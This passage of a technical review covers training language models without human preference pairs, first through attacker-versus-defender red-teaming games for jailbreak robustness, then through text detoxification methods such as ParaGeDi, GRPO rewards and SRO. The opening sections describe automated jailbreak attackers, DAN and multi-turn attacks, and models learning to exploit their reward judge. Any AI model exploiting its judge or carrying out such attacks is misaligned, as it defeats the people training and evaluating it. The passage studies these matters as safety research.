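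Attack success rates from different papers are not comparable. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B has a rate of 30.3% on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts in Liu and colleagues' paper, 36.5% in Wen and colleagues' and 38.6% in Paulus and colleagues'. The three papers used different judges and settings, so AdvGame's 1.2% and MAGIC's 2.3% on this test do not show which method is safer.

### Seed prompts and a judge in place of preference pairs

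None of the three teams collected human preference pairs for these games. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign. Wen and colleagues used 30,000 in the same proportions, and Paulus and colleagues used the plain prompts from the same collection. A seed prompt needs only a label for its intent, much as a Jigsaw comment needs only a toxicity label, and nobody has to write a good reply to it.

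In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the judge is a classifier whose verdicts on harm and refusal become rewards. In AdvGame, it is a general language model with written instructions, which a developer can edit to change the standard. Under those instructions, the judge rates both replies from 0 to 10 and gives a plain refusal of a harmful request only 3 to 5, because the developer wants a reply that engages with the user. This graded scale often lets the judge rank two replies even if both are bad. A pass-or-fail classifier would leave them tied, which is the problem of incomplete preference again.

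MAGIC needed extra data to get started. Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on 8,800 existing adversarial prompts, for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the reasoning, and on 20,000 benign prompts that another language model had rewritten. This data is still synthetic, but producing it requires access to a strong model that does not refuse the task. Supervision now depends on computing time and the quality of the judge instead of on human annotators.

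### Where the games break

A weak attacker leaves gaps in the defender's training. Llama3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues had to use a version with its safety training removed. They attribute the trained Llama's over-refusal to this attacker, which seldom produced the benign prompts that look most like attacks and so gave the defender too little practice in answering them. They suggest adding examples from outside the game, but the method would then depend on collected data again. An attacker can also become less varied during training. When Liu and colleagues trained one against a fixed defender, it ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Wen and colleagues found that what their attacker discovers depends heavily on its initial training and on the size of the model.

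The damage from judge errors is hard to notice during training, because a model that learns to exploit the judge gets higher rewards. In AdvGame, the judge that scored replies one at a time gave higher rewards in training and validation, while attack success on HarmBench tripled. A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than the 32-billion-parameter one, which Paulus and colleagues read as a warning of the same problem. Testing with a different judge is a partial safeguard. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a second classifier and found improvements on 8 of 11 measures compared with training on the first, so Self-RedTeam's gains are probably not specific to one judge. Wen and colleagues used the same classifier for training and for their main safety results. With GPT-4o as the judge, on HarmBench requests that no attacker had rewritten, MAGIC reduced the original model's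 attack success rate from 25.6% to 13.4%, a smaller improvement than the main results suggest.

The defender also learns mostly about the kinds of attack it meets in training. AdvGame's attacker writes readable text, and two outside attack programs that also write readable text succeeded against its Qwen model 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame had no advantage against a program that produces unreadable strings, which succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. On DAN, AdvGame's Llama model failed 42.0% of the time, while three other published defences, tested on a closely related Llama model, failed 1% of the time or less. Those defences answered fewer benign prompts, in one case only 11.2% of those in WildJailbreak, so part of their safety came from refusing more.

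Defending is even harder in longer conversations. Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns by instructing the attacker to take account of the defender's earlier replies, without first fine-tuning the attacker on example conversations. They tested the defender against an outside attack program that adapts over several turns and makes ten attempts at each harmful request. At least one attempt succeeded for 85.4% of the requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model and 89.9% for Self-RedTeam.

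## How unpaired text becomes a training signal

In AdvGame and MAGIC, a judge scores whatever the model writes, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. A developer can train a rewriter in a similar way, but the rewriter also has to preserve the original sentence's meaning, which a toxicity label doesn't measure. For example, a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments should accept "Have a nice day" as a rewrite of any insult. Human rewrites are examples of text that is both civil and faithful to the original. Without them, a developer can still use toxicity labels to train the model to be civil, but needs another way to make it preserve meaning.

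### Editing words and steering a paraphraser

The first methods had no rewrites to learn from. As *MultiParaDetox* (2024) notes, they used only corpora for classifying toxicity or hate speech, which mostly consist of separate labelled sentences. The most direct approach is to learn from the labels which words make a sentence toxic and change only those. Mask&Infill (2019) hides the toxic words and fills the gaps with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The method relies on the untouched words to preserve the meaning. But in "That's a stupid idea", BERT might replace "stupid" with "great", which is civil and fluent but reverses the meaning. CondBERT (2021) therefore chooses replacements based on both style and content.

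ParaGeDi (2021) writes a new sentence instead of filling gaps. A paraphraser assigns probabilities to each possible next word, and a second language model, trained on toxic and non-toxic text, shifts them towards civil words. Suppose the paraphraser gives "moron" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.4, and the second model puts the chance of a non-toxic sentence at 0.1 with "moron" and 0.9 with "person". The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the system writes "person" 86% of the time. The paraphraser constrains the meaning because it was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences with the same meaning.

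Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, ran these systems on hateful social media posts. The table gives the average scores.

| | STA | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the post | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Deleting listed toxic words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Mask&Infill | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DLSM (encoder-decoder) | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
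| BART trained on machine-written pairs | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Mask&Infill removed less toxicity than a list of banned words. CondBERT removed nearly all the toxicity, but its output was almost never fluent. ParaGeDi was the best of the older systems on this test. The comparison favours BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, because Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on posts from the same dataset but did not retrain the older systems.

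### Encoder-decoders with a style classifier

Another family of methods trains a model to rewrite whole sentences without a ready-made paraphraser. An encoder turns a sentence into a set of numbers, and a decoder writes a sentence from those numbers and a style label. When the label matches the original style, the decoder is trained to reproduce the original sentence. When the label is the opposite style, the data contains no correct rewrite to compare against, so a classifier scores the style of the output. Many of these methods also have the model turn its rewrite back into the original style, and a cycle loss penalises any difference from the original sentence.

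If $x$ is a sentence with style $s$, and $y$ is the model's rewrite in the other style $\bar s$, a typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(x\mid x,s)\;-\;\lambda_1\log C(\bar s\mid y)\;-\;\lambda_2\log P(x\mid y,s)$$

where $C$ is the classifier's probability for a style. The first and last terms are the constraint on meaning, and neither requires a human rewrite.

The cycle loss penalises good rewrites. "That's a stupid idea" and "That's an idiotic idea" should both become "That's a bad idea", but a model can't tell from that sentence which insult to restore. The cycle loss therefore rewards leaving traces of the insult, while the classifier rewards removing anything that tends to occur in toxic text, including the topic. DLSM (2020), a probabilistic version of this design, made 89% of the hateful posts non-toxic, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.31.

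### Pairs written by a language model

Once language models could follow instructions, a developer could use one to generate the missing rewrites and then train a smaller model on the resulting pairs. How well the rewrites preserve meaning depends on the larger model's skill at paraphrasing and on any filter the developer applies afterwards.

DetoxLLM's developers (2024) had ChatGPT write the civil versions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested that model on ParaDetox. It made 95% of the sentences non-toxic, but its SIM was 59 out of 100 and its J was 54.7, compared with 86 and 67.8 for the model that Logacheva and colleagues trained on human pairs. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to ChatGPT's tendency to rewrite entire sentences. In their sample of DetoxLLM's data, the reference rewrites had an average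 SIM of 45 with the toxic originals, so the trained model may have learned to paraphrase as loosely as its examples.

*SynthDetoxM* controls for this by filtering. Nine open models, each prompted with ten example pairs, rewrote toxic sentences from existing labelled datasets. A classifier removed refusals, and a threshold removed rewrites that were barely less toxic than the original. For each sentence, the pipeline kept the remaining candidate with the highest product of STA and SIM. This product penalises both copies of the input, which score low on STA, and refusals, which score low on SIM.

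*SynthDetoxM* tests the dataset's quality by training the same model, the 3-billion-parameter mT0-XL, on either human or machine pairs. It reports two slightly different sets of J scores for these models, and the table gives both.

| | 400 human pairs | 400 machine pairs | 4,000 machine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.383 or 0.446 | 0.463 or 0.460 | 0.484 or 0.482 |
| Russian | 0.434 or 0.472 | 0.478 or 0.475 | 0.521 or 0.546 |
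| Spanish | 0.335 or 0.344 | 0.416 or 0.402 | 0.471 or 0.470 |

On the second set of scores, 400 machine pairs are barely better than 400 human pairs in German and Russian, though they still lead in Spanish. Using ten times as many pairs helps in all three languages. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on the full machine-written set 59% of the time and the model trained on human pairs 19% of the time. The J scores are somewhat biased towards machine pairs, because the filter selected those pairs for high STA and SIM, which are also part of J. The method still used human rewrites for the ten examples shown to the models.

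Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in English. They repeated the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o mini instead of crowd workers, which produced 19,726 pairs, and fine-tuned BART separately on the human and machine pairs. The model trained on human pairs scored 0.96 for non-toxicity, 0.85 for content and 0.71 for fluency, while the model trained on machine pairs scored 0.98, 0.70 and 0.91. Yuan and colleagues call the two comparable overall, but the model trained on machine pairs wrote smoother sentences that were further from the originals, a pattern also found in DetoxLLM.

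They also had GPT-4o mini check whether each rewrite was non-toxic and kept the meaning, and compared its answers with those from thresholds on automatic scores. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 on toxicity but only 0.55 on meaning, which the toxicity labels don't cover.

Posts are also lost when the model refuses to rewrite them. To build ParaDeHate, a dataset of rewritten hate speech, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 11,905 hateful posts. It failed to rewrite 4,103, and a second prompt recovered only 474 of those. The final 8,276 pairs therefore leave out 30% of the posts, probably including many of the most hateful. The counts add up exactly, so either the checks on meaning and toxicity rejected no rewrites or Yuan and colleagues counted rejected rewrites as refusals.

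Later work on model detoxification also uses machine-written pairs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) has a language model rewrite its own toxic continuations, then uses the contrast between the original and rewritten versions to make the model less toxic. In a set built from 20,000 prompts, a classifier labeled 0.01% of the rewrites toxic. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses machine-written toxic and non-toxic paraphrases as a benchmark, PARATOX.

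### Reinforcement learning on toxic sentences alone

A model trained to imitate rewrites also learns their faults. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's own attempts, so the training data need only contain toxic sentences. SRO, from 2024, also trains a model on its own rewrites, which a classifier marks as pass or fail. Yu and colleagues used GRPO with a graded reward, in a method the published version calls GEM.

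Their training began with a small amount of parallel data. They took 20% of ParaDetox's training pairs, 2,186 in all, and discarded those whose two sentences had a similarity below 0.5, which left 2,011. After fine-tuning a language model on these, they ran GRPO on the toxic sentences from the whole training set, without the rewrites. For each toxic sentence $s$, the model wrote four candidates, and each candidate $o$ received the reward

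$$R(s,o)=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}(o)+\mathrm{Sim}(s,o)$$

NonToxic is the probability a classifier assigns to a text being non-toxic. Sim constrains meaning and is a cosine similarity like SIM, but it uses a different sentence encoder. Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5.

GRPO then turns the four rewards into advantages, as in MAGIC. The table works through this for "That's a stupid idea", with made-up scores.

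| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That's a stupid idea. | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.97 |
| That's an idiotic idea. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.15 | −1.02 |
| That's a bad idea. | 0.98 | 0.85 | 5.75 | 1.16 |
| Have a nice day. | 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.05 | 0.83 |

Every token in a candidate gets the same advantage $A$. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta D$$

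Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under an earlier version, and $D$ estimates how far the current model has moved from the reference model, the copy saved after fine-tuning on pairs. In standard GRPO, the earlier version in $\rho$ is the model that generated the candidates, but Yu and colleagues' formula uses the reference model there too. The clip function limits how much the model changes in response to one batch. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the first term stops growing once the token's probability has risen to 1.2 times its earlier value when $A$ is positive, or fallen to 0.8 times that value when $A$ is negative.

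This method can learn from differences between failed rewrites, which pass-or-fail labels would treat as equal. In the table, the two insults get different rewards because their similarity scores differ. This ranking isn't very helpful, however, because it puts the unchanged sentence above the attempted edit. If all four candidates were equally toxic, GRPO would push the model towards copying the input.

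### When the reward favours changing the subject

In the example, "Have a nice day" has a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely. If $\lambda$ were 1, it would score below the group average and training would make it less likely. But a low $\lambda$ also rewards removing toxicity less. In Yu and colleagues' tests, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 increased STA from 92.85 to 95.98 and lowered SIM from 84.54 to 82.39. Raising $\lambda$ to 7 lowered STA slightly. They suggest that the classifier in the reward misses some subtle toxicity that the evaluation classifier detects, so giving it more weight has no further benefit.

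*AMEND* addresses the same weakness in weighted sums with thresholds, and involves no training. A 4-billion-parameter model writes three candidates, following instructions to edit as little as possible, to change the tone or to paraphrase. It then scores each candidate separately for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The method rejects any candidate that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency before ranking the rest by a weighted sum, so "Have a nice day" would never reach the ranking.

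On 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among the three candidates gave a J of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single instruction. *AMEND* does not compare the thresholds with a weighted sum over the same candidates, so the gain may come just from having three candidates to choose from. Repeating the procedure for up to three rounds added only 0.006. A version that uses less compute, making at most one targeted repair, scored 0.660 on another 100 sentences, compared with 0.611 for the version with up to three rounds. These scores use *AMEND*'s own version of J, so they can't be compared with Yu and colleagues' results.

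### What the paired start contributes

Yu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B and the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox.

| Training | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 |
| GRPO only | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 |
| 20% of pairs, then GRPO | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 |
| 20% of pairs, filtered, then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |

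GRPO without any pairs raised J by more than 22 points but still fell 17 points short of the full method. Refusals, which count as a J of 0, account for roughly half of that gap, or somewhat less if the refused sentences were also harder to rewrite. The untrained model refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 sentences, and the model trained with GRPO alone refused 99. Excluding refusals, J is about 51 for the untrained model and 62 for GRPO alone.

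Most of the remaining gap comes from how well the rewrites preserve meaning. When the untrained model did answer, more than 99% of its rewrites were non-toxic, but their SIM averaged only 52. GRPO raised this to 70, and starting with human pairs raised it to 82. The pairs apparently taught the model to make small edits, which the similarity reward alone did not fully achieve. Yu and colleagues ran this test only on Llama. Qwen2.5-7B might have needed the pairs less, since it scored 63.91 when prompted with five examples, compared with 37.49 for Llama.

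The full method scored 69.61, higher than both the 67.83 of Logacheva and colleagues' model, which learned from all the pairs, and the 65.36 of the human rewrites. With Qwen the method scored 68.26. But the lead over the older model is unreliable. When Yu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the similarity threshold and the share of pairs, they seem to have compared the settings on the test set, because the results for their chosen settings are identical to their headline test result. Of the nine other settings they report for Llama, eight scored below 67.83. Their choice of 20% of the pairs is also uncertain, since 10% scored 68.54 and 40% scored 67.33, and differences this small could be chance. The safer conclusion is that GRPO with a fifth of the pairs roughly matches ordinary training with all of them.

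Even the 20% figure may understate how much human writing the method used. Yu and colleagues trained the reward classifier on "the training set". If this means all of ParaDetox's training data, they also used the remaining human rewrites, as unpaired examples of civil text.

### Results outside ParaDetox

GRPO has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar text. Yu and colleagues tested the same models on samples from DetoxLLM's dataset and from a detoxification dataset on Hugging Face. The table shows J on all three test sets.

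| | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM data | Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rewrites | 65.36 | 42.97 | 40.00 |
| Logacheva and colleagues' model | 67.83 | 41.43 | 65.50 |
| DetoxLLM | 54.70 | 46.08 | 55.63 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 65.36 | 44.47 | 68.73 |
| Llama, 20% of pairs and GRPO | 69.61 | 51.34 | 72.65 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on all pairs | 66.94 | 40.57 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, 20% of pairs and GRPO | 68.26 | 51.94 | 71.39 |

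On DetoxLLM's data, GRPO beats fine-tuning on all the pairs by about 7 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen. It also beats DetoxLLM, which had trained on that kind of data. This gain is more convincing than the small lead on ParaDetox because it appears with both models and on both outside datasets. GRPO probably does better because the model explores many rewrites of each sentence during training, whereas fine-tuning teaches it only one.

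On DetoxLLM's data, 26% to 29% of the GRPO models' rewrites were still toxic. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to web addresses, usernames and emojis in the inputs. They also report that the method handles implicit toxicity poorly, because the training data contain few examples of it.

### What missing pairs cost at CLEF 2025

A contest at CLEF 2025, a conference on evaluating language technology, allows a comparison of languages with and without parallel data. The organisers' call for entries, *TextDetox CLEF 2025*, asked teams to train on nine languages and generalise to six new ones. The organisers supplied 400 human pairs for each of the nine and none for Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). CodaLab's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2025)* lists 600 test sentences per language. The table shows average J scores from *GemDetox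 at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, which describes the system with the highest average in both groups.

| | Nine languages with pairs | Six languages without pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.058 |
| Deleting listed toxic words | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.026 |
| Translating to English, rewriting and translating back | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.139 |

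Missing pairs cannot explain the drop for GPT-4 and for word deletion, because neither baseline trained on the contest's pairs. Their drop is a rough measure of how much harder it was to score well in the second group of languages. Subtracting it from mT0's drop leaves between 0.045 and 0.077 as the effect of having no pairs. This estimate assumes that the mT0 baseline had trained on detoxification pairs. *GemDetox* describes it as a model with no fine-tuning, but that seems doubtful because it beats GPT-4 in the first group.

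The GemDetox team filled the gap with machine-made pairs. They translated all 3,600 human pairs into each of the six new languages and used their own model to rewrite more toxic sentences. After filtering, they had 17,795 pairs across the fifteen languages. On the development set, the last two rounds of training raised J from 0.592 to 0.642 in the languages without human pairs, and from 0.650 to 0.692 in the others. The first gain is based on only 100 sentences per language. The system also sampled three rewrites per sentence and, according to *GemDetox*, chose among them by scoring each against "the available reference neutral sentence". New comments have no such reference, so some of the system's scores may be higher than it would get in actual use.

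The underlying model's proficiency in a language seems to matter more than whether the language has pairs. GemDetox scored 0.802 in French, which had no human pairs, and 0.446 in Amharic, which had 400. About 30% of the Amharic rewrites the team checked by hand were ungrammatical or meaningless. In Tatar, deleting words on a toxic-word list scored 0.573, compared with 0.556 for GemDetox and 0.468 for GPT-4. Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025), who also entered the contest, single out dictionary-based methods for low-resource languages such as Tatar.

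The organisers later rescored the entries with a language model they had fine-tuned on human comparisons of rewrites. GemDetox scored 0.798 in the languages with pairs and 0.720 in those without, while the human rewrites scored 0.820 and 0.828. GemDetox thus trailed the human rewrites by 0.022 in the first group and 0.108 in the second. The comparisons came from the 2024 contest, which covered only the nine languages with pairs, so the scores for the other six are less certain.

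## The rewriting model against a toxicity screener, step by step

Xie and colleagues introduced Stackelberg response optimization (SRO) in October 2024. The rewriting model trains on toxic sentences alone, and its only feedback is whether a classifier passes or fails each rewrite. Unlike the GRPO method of Yu and colleagues, SRO needs no human rewrites, graded toxicity score or measure of similarity, though it starts from a model that can already paraphrase.

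### The players and their moves

The leader is the rewriting model, a T5 text-to-text model with earlier training in paraphrasing. The follower is the screener, a binary toxicity classifier. For each toxic sentence in the Jigsaw training data, a round has four steps:

1. The model receives the sentence $x$ with an instruction to paraphrase it.
2. The model samples a rewrite $y$ from its output probabilities $f_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
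3. The screener returns $a=1$ (pass) if it classifies $y$ as non-toxic and $a=0$ (fail) otherwise.
4. Training adjusts $\theta$ in a direction that depends on $a$.

The screener is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes a score from the words in a text and passes the text if the score falls on the non-toxic side of a boundary. Its goal in the game is to label text correctly. Its cost is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-ts)$, where $s$ is the score and $t$ is 1 for a text that really is non-toxic and −1 for a toxic one. This cost is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Xie and colleagues trained the SVM on Jigsaw comments, froze it and treated it as the follower's best response (BR). The leader's problem is then

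$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{x} u(x,a^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^*=\mathrm{BR}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $u$ is the leader's cost. They first describe $u$ as either 0 or 1. If a failure costs 1, the leader's goal is simply to have as few failed rewrites as possible. They then replace $u$ with a loss adapted from DPO.

### A loss with two branches

The loss uses the implied reward from DPO, which compares the model with its frozen reference copy $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

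$$h(y\mid x)=\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For one sentence and its rewrite, the SRO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(a\big[h(y\mid x)-h(x\mid x)\big]+(1-a)\big[-h(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Since $a$ is either 0 or 1, only one of the square brackets counts at a time.

If the rewrite passes, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h(y\mid x)-h(x\mid x))$. This is the DPO loss with the rewrite as the preferred text and the toxic input as the rejected one. The term $h(x\mid x)$ is positive if the model has become more likely than the reference to copy its input word for word, and negative if it has become less likely. The gradient is

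$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pass}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(h(x\mid x)-h(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x)}{f_\theta(x\mid x)}$$

Each training step therefore makes the rewrite more likely and copying less likely.

The pass branch gives quite a precise training signal when the rewrite is a light edit. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model turns "That's a stupid idea" into "That's a bad idea", the terms for "That's a" are the same in both sentences and cancel. The step therefore mainly raises the probability of "bad" and lowers that of "stupid" at that position. *DCRM* (2025) hypothesizes that preference training works better when the desired difference makes up a large part of the total difference between the two texts, as it does in a light edit. A rewrite that changes the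 whole sentence gives a more diffuse signal. If the screener wrongly passes an exact copy, all the terms cancel and the model learns nothing from it, which is the best outcome for that kind of error.

If the rewrite fails, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-h(y\mid x))$, with gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fail}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(h(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Each step makes the failed rewrite less likely, but the loss includes no better rewrite to make more likely. A better rewrite could also offset the penalty on harmless words that the two share. Without one, after a failure on "That's an idiotic idea", training lowers the probability of "That's" and "idea" along with "idiotic".

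When training makes a failed rewrite less likely, it makes other outputs more likely, and these may be no better. Suppose the model copies the input with probability 0.5, writes "That's an idiotic idea" with probability 0.3 and "That's a bad idea" with probability 0.1, and writes something else the rest of the time. If training halves the 0.3 and the other outputs share the difference in proportion to their probabilities, copying gains about 0.11 and the civil rewrite about 0.02. The model will then copy more often and fail again, and training will make copying less likely. Repeated failures can eventually lead to the civil rewrite, but only if the model gives it some probability to begin with.

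### Why the step size hardly adapts

Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. Suppose that training has raised the log-ratio $\log(f_\theta/f_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to 2 for a passing rewrite and lowered it to −3 for a copy of the input. The rewrite is now about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the copy about a twentieth as likely. The two values of $h$ are 0.02 and −0.03, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.05)$, or about 0.668. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when every log-ratio was 0, so this large change in the model's behaviour has lowered it by less than 4%.

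If a rewrite with a log-ratio of 2 fails instead, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.02)$, or about 0.703.

The factor in front of each gradient is supposed to adapt the step size, like the weight in DPO. Xie and colleagues expect it to speed up learning when a failed rewrite has a high $h$. In the two cases above, the factor is 0.00488 for the pass and 0.00505 for the fail, both very close to its value at the start of training, $\beta/2 = 0.005$.

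The table shows the factor on the fail branch, divided by $\beta/2$ so that 1 means no adaptation, for several log-ratios. For comparison, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* used $\beta$ values including 0.1 and 0.7 in its experiments.

| Log-ratio of the failed rewrite | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
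| −2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.99 |

With $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor moves far from 1 only when log-ratios approach 100 in size. A log-ratio of −10 means that the sentence has become 22,000 times less likely, but it makes the step only 5% smaller.

In the other direction, the log-ratio for a short sentence cannot get near 100, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model gives each of the ten tokens in a rewrite a typical probability of 0.3, the log-probability of the whole rewrite is about −12. The log-ratio therefore cannot rise above about 12, and the factor cannot be more than about 6% above $\beta/2$. As Xie and colleagues ran it, SRO takes steps of nearly constant weight.

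### The fail branch is negative preference optimization

The fail branch has the same form as a loss that already existed for unlearning, the task of making a trained model forget part of its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from DPO, dropped the preferred response and kept the rejected one. In the notation used here, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

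The expression after the minus sign inside $\sigma$ is $h(y\mid x)$, so this loss is $2/\beta$ times SRO's fail loss. The gradients differ by the same factor. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weights $\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(y\mid x)$ by $2\sigma(h)$, and SRO weights it by $\beta\sigma(h)$. At $\beta=0.01$, the factor is 200. It doesn't affect the balance between SRO's two branches, because neither branch includes it. Zhang and colleagues also note that AdamW, a common optimiser, is in practice insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

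Xie and colleagues do not cite this work, which appeared about six months before theirs. SRO adds the combination, in which the screener's verdict determines whether a rewrite goes into ordinary DPO or NPO.

The work on unlearning shows what can go wrong when training only makes text less likely. The older approach, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of unwanted text with a constant weight. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon ruins the model, which starts to produce repeated words or gibberish. NPO's weight is meant to prevent this by shrinking once a text has become much less likely than under the reference model. For logistic regression, a simplified setting, they prove that the model's parameters drift linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

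They then tested both on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 invented authors and still answer questions about the rest. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors gave meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's usefulness.

This protection disappears when $\beta$ is very small. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of NPO becomes that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the first column of the table above shows that 0.01 is already close to that limit for ordinary sentences. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify a related weakness that occurs at any $\beta$. The model starts out equal to the reference, so the weight starts at 1 and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent early in training. Their alternative removes the reference model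 from the loss. SRO nearly does the same by accident, because the reference model enters its gradient only through the factor that hardly changes.

SRO should still be less prone to collapse than this comparison suggests. Unlearning methods lower the probability of the same fixed texts in every pass through the data, while SRO's fail branch lowers the probability of rewrites that the current model has just written. Once the model stops writing a certain insult, training therefore stops lowering that insult's probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

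The fixed texts in SRO are the toxic inputs, and the pass branch can lower the probability of each one up to 15 times, once per pass through the data. Raising the probability of the civil rewrite gives some protection, because it cancels most of the effect on words the two sentences share. The riskiest period is probably the start of training with a weak rewriter. If 80% of rewrites fail, four updates in five lower the probability of a sentence without raising that of any specific alternative. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the absence of positive examples as a feature of NPO, since there are often none available for unlearning. But Zhang and colleagues found that giving more weight to ordinary training on retained text improved both forgetting and usefulness, up to a point. They suggest that the retained text helps the model keep its sentence patterns while it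 loses specific facts. SRO has no such text to use when a rewrite fails.

### How much of a game remains

The frozen SVM's decision rule is a fixed function $g$. Replacing the best response with $a=g(y)$ removes the constraint from the leader's problem, which becomes ordinary optimisation. Committing first then has no strategic value, as with a fixed list of attack prompts.

It is also doubtful whether the SVM remains a best response during training. It was trained to label comments written by Wikipedia editors, but its objective in the game is to label the model's rewrites correctly. These are different kinds of text, and the difference grows as the rewriter learns. For example, a screener that relies on known words may have no weight for the spelling "stoopid". If the rewriter produced that spelling, the frozen screener would keep passing it, whereas a best-responding follower would learn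 to reject it.

*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with this kind of follower for a privacy problem. A local model breaks a sensitive question into harmless-looking parts before sending them to an outside model, and an attacker tries to reconstruct the question from the parts. In each round, Yao and colleagues retrain the attacker on the parts that the local model now produces. They then use the attacker to score several ways of splitting each question, and train the local model with DPO on the best and the worst. On biomedical questions, with one pair of models, the attacker's top-ranked guess succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% under the best of four earlier methods, and the answers were also better. The privacy gain is small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the attacker.

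Other Stackelberg methods also have followers that depend on the leader. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the follower is a second model that responds to the leader's output, and in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, it is a worst-case preference distribution.

Retraining the toxicity screener would require new labels, because someone has to decide whether a misspelling like "stoopid" is still an insult. At ParaDetox's price of less than a cent per label, a developer could have 10,000 rewrites checked for under $100.

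SRO's loss also doesn't behave like a leader's loss in the game, which should be higher when a rewrite fails the screener than when it passes. At the start of training, all log-ratios are 0, so the loss is 0.693 in both cases. Later, a failed rewrite with a log-ratio of −5 has a loss of 0.668, the same as the passing rewrite in the example above. The loss is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model is getting past the screener.

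The updates are easier to justify than the loss. With both factors near $\beta/2$, a rewrite that passes gets an upward push of about $\beta/2$ and a rewrite that fails gets an equal push downward. Averaged over the rewrites that the model might sample, these pushes are $\beta$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\tfrac12)\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,P(a=1\mid x)$$

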